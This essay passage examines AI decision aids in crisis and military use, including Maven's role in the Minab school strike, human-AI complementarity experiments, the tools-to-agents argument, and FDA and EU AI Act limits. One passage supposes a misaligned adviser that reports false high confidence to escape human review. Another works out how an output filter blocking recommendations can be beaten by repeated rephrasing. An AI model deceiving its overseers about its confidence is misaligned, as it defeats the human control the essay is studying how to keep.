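An average of 86 seconds between targets doesn't measure how long people considered each one, because many teams can work at once and some may have finished their work before the war began. At that pace, 21 teams working around the clock could give every target 30 minutes of review. Outsiders can't work out how much attention each target received without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when they started.

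Staff numbers matter as much as speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both handled the same number of targets, each target in the exercises received about 1% as much staff time. A military could use some of the time AI saves to examine targets more carefully, but it could also use all of it to reduce staff or strike more targets.

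How much the AI contributed in Iran is disputed. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the Pentagon and Palantir, which supplies the software, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor only assumed that it was central to the pace of strikes.

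The dispute matters most for the attack on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The fullest account comes from people involved in the internal review who told Bloomberg of a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

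According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven listed it among its recommended targets. Some staff trusted such recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that Maven had ordered the strike.

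These accounts are compatible, because a person can make the final decision using an old record that nobody had time, or felt any need, to check. If the sources are right, having a person make that decision did not prevent the error.

A checking aid might have helped. Suppose software had compared all 1,000 targets with recent satellite images and public maps, and flagged 5% of them. If each flag took 20 minutes to resolve, the 50 flags would have taken about 17 hours of staff time, or under six hours for three people working in parallel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get AI features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

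The shortage of time may have been partly a choice, since the United States and Israel decided when to begin the campaign. Some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, would have needed a quick decision, but planners could have spent longer on buildings and other fixed sites. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Before a government accepts an AI recommendation because there is no time for anything else, it should ask who set the deadline and what would happen if the decision took another hour.

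### What time pressure does to judgement

People also make terrible mistakes under pressure without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and O'Connor recalls that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. An aid should therefore be judged by whether hurried people do better with it than without it.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) made that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments totalling 1,372 people, they set reasoning problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. Many participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

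The second experiment added time pressure. A correct AI made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, so good advice is more valuable under time pressure. But a faulty AI still made people less accurate. The participants were solving puzzles with little at stake, so the results may not apply to crisis officials, who have training and colleagues.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure can change which kind of AI assistance is most useful to people solving logic puzzles. People who tended to over-rely on AI also used the assistance differently from those who didn't. An aid that works well in a test without time pressure may therefore do worse in a crisis, so a government should test it on its own staff under realistic time limits.

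Both studies used AI that supplied answers, so they don't show how well hurried people use evidence alone. The longer decision times in Benk and Miller's experiment are concerning. An official with two minutes might skip most of a page of evidence or settle on whatever appears first. If time is short, a computing aid should show a few forecasts and a surfacing aid one or two facts, even though shorter output gives the designer more influence over what the official sees.

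### Matching the aid to the time

The available time limits which functions are useful:

| Time available | What fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An alert, or a response that people approved in advance | Disconnect one substation for 30 minutes if an unauthorised command reaches its breakers |
| Minutes | Automatic checks of claims, forecasts for each option, one or two surfaced facts, and a choice among prepared responses | Decide whether to isolate the whole northern section |
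| Days | Exploring rival explanations, independent checks, review of draft decisions and debate about values | Decide whether to blame the rival publicly or retaliate |

Whether an aid is fast enough depends on the task as well as the time available. An aid can verify a digital signature in seconds, but even days may not make an estimate of a rival's intentions much more reliable.

Prepared responses can save more time than a recommendation. Suppose that ministers have already debated four responses to a grid attack, written down when each is acceptable and authorized the official to choose among them. During an attack, she might need 5 minutes to check that the situation fits the written conditions and 1 minute to issue the order. With fast analysis, the whole response takes 6.4 minutes, compared with 12.4 minutes when using the recommending adviser. People still weigh the options, but they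 do most of it before the crisis, when they have weeks instead of minutes.

A prepared response can also give an official time to make a decision that nobody should make in advance. If the intruders would reach the control system in 10 minutes, the 20.4-minute cycle is too slow. But if disconnecting one substation for 30 minutes would delay them by 30 minutes, the official would have 40 minutes, enough to consider the larger choice with narrow-scope aids and finish with almost 20 minutes to spare.

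Software that disconnects the substation takes an action, so it is not a narrow-scope aid. It is still compatible with human control if accountable people chose the trigger, the action and its limits. The trigger needs to be a fact that staff can check, such as a command without a valid signature. If the trigger is "the AI judges that a serious attack is under way", the ministers have approved the response but let the AI decide when to use it.

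A rival that learns what triggers an automatic response can set it off deliberately, for example by sending false commands to several substations so that the country cuts off its own power. Automatic responses should therefore be small and easy to reverse, with a limit on how many can run at once. Retaliation should not be automatic, because nobody can undo it after discovering that the logs were forged.

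Advance approval also becomes outdated. A plan to disconnect a substation may be harmless when ministers approve it but dangerous once a hospital connects to the same line. A government could make each approval expire after six months and have engineers check the network map before ministers renew the approval.

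## Whether the limits hold under competition

The crisis desk would respond several minutes sooner with an aid that recommends what to do than with one that only checks, calculates or informs, and some rivals will give up human judgement to gain those minutes. A government that limits its aids therefore has to keep those limits even when rivals drop theirs.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such limits are unstable. Gwern expects AI agents, which act on their own, to displace tool AIs for economic and technical reasons.

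Competition gives firms an economic reason to remove human overseers, who are slow and make mistakes. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's high-speed trading, better software can at most double the firm's speed, while a competitor without an overseer doesn't have this limit. Trading firms therefore keep few people in the process, and when the software goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone works out why.

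Gwern also describes "advanced chess", where each player is a person with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, so it was close to a verification-only aid. Later, people let programs propose the moves and chose among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. The program went from checking to recommending to playing in roughly a decade because players who gave it more to do won more games.

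In chess, a bad division of labour between player and computer quickly leads to lost games. Governments face few grid attacks and may never learn whether another response would have worked better, so competition should push them toward delegation more slowly than it pushes chess players. But they could also delegate too much without finding out.

The technical reason is that systems learn and reason better if they can choose what to do next. A medical trial that can stop once the evidence is clear may need far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. The Go program AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This argument holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares agents and tools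 only on how well they do the task, which may leave out the harm from a rare disaster.

This second reason is less of a threat to narrow-scope aids. An aid could act as an agent in its research, deciding for itself to open the third server's logs or spend longer on the contractor's password, and still leave the choice of response to the official. But choosing what to investigate would give it the prosecutor's kind of influence over her decision.

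*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about a tool asked for the best plan. The AI itself is one of the most capable resources available, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. On the crisis desk, that plan might be "isolate the northern section and let this system operate the breakers". An aid that only computes could also end up operating the breakers if the official asked it to forecast that option and the forecast looked better than the others.

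The products of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the economic argument. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex, which edit files and run programs instead of only suggesting code. Dozens of agents produced Axiom Math's formal proof. Maven began with intelligence analysis and now also recommends strikes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

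Defenders of tools can reply that much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action. But Gwern points out that GPT-3 was trained only this way and could already imitate agents well. It may therefore take little extra work to turn a strong predictor into an agent.

Still, aids that leave the action to people have survived in some demanding jobs. German radiologists decide what to do about a safety-net alert, and American aircrews decide how to respond to a threat warning. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents, and Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically. Agents seem to have advanced fastest where mistakes are easy to detect and undo, as when a program fails its tests or a proof checker rejects a step. Retaliation against the wrong country is hard to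 detect as a mistake and hard to undo, so a government has its own reasons to keep people in charge of it. Isolating part of a grid is easier to reverse, so the pressure to automate it will be stronger.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

The pressure also depends on how much accuracy people lose by deciding for themselves. For questions with known answers, let G be the share that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and L the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right. Then:

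accuracy lost if people decide everything = L − G

People can't correct more answers than the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, they might correct as many as 30 answers in every hundred, but if it is wrong 2% of the time, they can correct at most two. They can still change many of its right answers to wrong ones. Unless people improve as fast as the AI does, the accuracy lost by having them decide instead of the AI grows each year.

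Two experiments measured how much people can add to AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 members of the public and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, followed up with stronger models, 416 people and 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. Both experiments used the most common answer among several people as the human answer to each question.

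| | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI wrong, people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Always picking the right answer if either had it | About 78% | 78.0% |

Always choosing correctly between the human and AI answers would therefore raise accuracy 9 to 13 percentage points above the AI alone, but it is hard to know when to prefer the human answer. Xu and colleagues used people's answers when the AI's confidence was low, which raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain the experiment could not distinguish from chance. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

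Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better. The team chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so the larger human contribution in their experiment isn't a sign that people are catching up with AI.

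People corrected an AI's errors less often when they had its help. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw up to three candidate answers from the AI, each with a short argument. A second kind of help, which split questions into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect with Google's Gemini. Both kinds made people more accurate when the AI was right, so the loss barely showed in their overall accuracy. The comparison was not randomised, but the drop is large.

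Neither team tested narrow-scope aids, so these results count only against aids that supply answers. Shi and colleagues suggest next testing aids that give evidence without a verdict, because that approach worked in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. They also found that people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, so an official who wants to test her AI adviser's claim may learn more from an independent analyst than from a second AI.

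*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study led from MIT, examines which decisions an organisation should automate. Participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. They measured how accurate people were at each probability, used the results to design several arrangements for human-AI collaboration, and tested these on new participants.

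| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without help | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People did worse than the AI on those cases because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. They did better than the AI on the uncertain cases, scoring about 62% where the AI's probability was 50%.

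The second row is a fair stand-in for a narrow-scope aid, because such an aid would show a probability beside a claim. Requiring people to make every decision lowered accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the best arrangement and more than doubled the human time per statement, from about 20 seconds to 45. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no detectable difference. An organisation judged only by accuracy and cost would have little use for the aid and a strong reason to automate.

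### What accuracy leaves open

Every question in these experiments had an answer key, but there is none for whether sparing 600,000 homes a blackout justifies a higher risk of escalation, because the answer depends on what the government values. A more accurate AI can forecast both outcomes better, but that does not give it the authority to weigh them. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that AI oversight requires people to judge whether a model does what people intend, especially in situations unlike those the AI has encountered before.

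The economists' rule also depends on the AI being well calibrated and reporting its confidence honestly. A rival that forges logs successfully will make the desk's AI confidently wrong, and the rule would then let the AI decide the forged cases without review. A misaligned adviser could also avoid review in selected cases by reporting high confidence in them. Its average accuracy on past cases would not reveal this, since it could be right about thousands of routine alarms and wrong about the one that mattered to its goal.

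Human review helps only if people catch such cases. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, groups judged whether detailed plans by AI agents were safe. They identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI help. These results suggest that people can catch most unsafe plans and that the AI help didn't improve detection, although nobody had designed the plans to fool the reviewers.

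This reply to the accuracy argument is sound. It supports keeping people in charge of aims and evidence thresholds, and having them check a sample of the cases in which the AI is confident, but it doesn't justify having them settle every factual question. An official who insisted on deciding herself whether each of 40,000 log lines was suspicious would add errors and delay without protecting any of her government's values.

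### Limits in medicine and European law

Regulators have already tried to write limits of this kind into rules. A 2016 US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision without replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the software doesn't qualify, its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. This gives makers a commercial reason to stay within the limit, which is a sensible way to resist competitive pressure.

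The FDA has nevertheless loosened this limit. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, even where only one made medical sense. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA still interprets the law that way but no longer intends to enforce the requirement where only one option is "clinically appropriate". For example, software can now name a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Covington notes that the agency hasn't explained how developers should judge what is clinically appropriate, so the size of the exception is unclear.

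The old requirement for a list did not rule out recommendations, because the FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments, which puts one action first. The agency's main concern is whether the doctor can review the reasoning. It still holds that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble over the next 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, while software that predicts long-term risk may not be.

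Competition works against the limits, since an adviser saves the most in urgent decisions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) connects the new guidance with the FDA's wish to get such products to market faster. An article in the National Law Review points out that the agency had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier. Covington sees no fundamental change of approach, so the case shows that one part of the limit was loosened while another part held.

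The EU's AI Act comes closer to the narrow-scope proposal. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and migration. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system in one of the listed areas declare that it isn't high-risk if the system is meant to do at least one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data.
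2. Improve the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The second and third resemble a check on a draft decision, and the fourth could cover much of what a computing or surfacing aid does. The exemption has little practical effect yet because the amending law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is not binding. In *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected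 a final version by the end of the year.

The draft would make the exemption hard to exploit. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission would assess linked parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision, so a supplier couldn't qualify for the exemption by splitting a recommending system into "preparatory" parts. Having a person sign the result wouldn't be enough either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, although it may help a provider show that the task is preparatory.

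The exemption is in tension with the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's highest court refused to treat a credit score as a mere "preparatory act". The AI Act avoids a direct conflict by always classing a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. But the Act's test still depends on what the provider intends the system to do, while the court looked at what lenders did with the output. A tool that only marks benefit applications as incomplete might qualify as preparatory under the Act. If officials then rejected almost every application it marked, the court's reasoning would suggest that the tool was making the decisions.

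Neither set of rules applies to the crisis desk, where military users have advice instead. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urges commanders to give decision aids a clear operational scope and to train the people who use them. Scope here mainly means the situations in which a system is fit for use. A commander could follow this advice and still use an aid that recommends targets, as long as it does so only in the conditions it was designed for.

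### A limit that one question can undo

A general-purpose model that can check a log, forecast a blackout and list the people who had access to a substation can also recommend what to do if the official types "What would you do?" She needs no new software or permission to ask, and she has a strong reason to do so when she is tired and working at two in the morning.

The European Commission's draft addresses a civilian version of this problem. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful, the draft treats it as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently rules them out. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. These rules work on companies because regulators can read their advertisements and manuals. They would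 do little to restrain a foreign ministry that keeps its instructions to its AI secret.

One technical remedy is an output filter, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks any that names or ranks actions. It would stop the official from getting a recommendation by accident, but it would be much less effective if she were determined to get one. If a filter catches 95% of recommendations and she rephrases her question ten times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. The filter could also miss a recommendation phrased as a forecast.

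Purpose-built models are harder to misuse. A simulator of the electricity network can't recommend retaliation, because its only outputs are voltages and outages. LawZero's planned Predictor would give only probabilities. But a short script could get a forecast from such a model for each option, apply a weight for escalation and display the option that scores best. The combined system would then recommend an option, even though the model itself remained narrow. Specialised models may also miss anything their builders left out, such as the contractor, and a government that relied on them would give up the breadth that makes general models useful.

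A procedural remedy restricts people instead of software. The desk could record every question put to the AI and require the official to write down her reasons before she issues an order. Auditors could then find the night she asked "What would you do?" and compare her stated reasons with the answer. The procedure can't stop her from asking, and the paperwork takes time. It can also fail if her superiors care only about results, because they may ignore the breach when the advice was good and blame her for caution when a rival moved faster. Of the three domestic remedies, though, only this one would reveal a gradual slide into delegation whichever model she used.

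None of these measures reassures a rival. It can count missile silos by satellite, but the difference between a narrow-scope aid and a recommending one may be a single sentence on a screen inside a secure building. Even if a state published its filter and procedures, its rival would have no proof that the crisis desk used them.

That makes reciprocal agreements difficult. Let B be what a state gains by secretly using recommending advisers, C what it loses if the other side finds out and abandons the agreement, and p the chance of discovery. Keeping the agreement is the better choice, on narrow self-interest, when:

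p × C > B

If C is five times B, the chance of discovery has to exceed 20%. The chance of discovering a sentence typed on a secure network is probably far lower. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is valuable as a shared norm, but it included no means of inspection.

States can do better by agreeing on conduct that others can see. Two rivals might promise to wait 24 hours before retaliating for a cyber intrusion, while remaining free to disconnect their own systems at once. Each could see if the other broke the promise without inspecting its software. The delay would also remove most of the advantage of a faster adviser, so both sides would have less reason to use one. The promise would be weakest where attribution is uncertain, because a state that struck back early through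 a criminal gang could deny responsibility.
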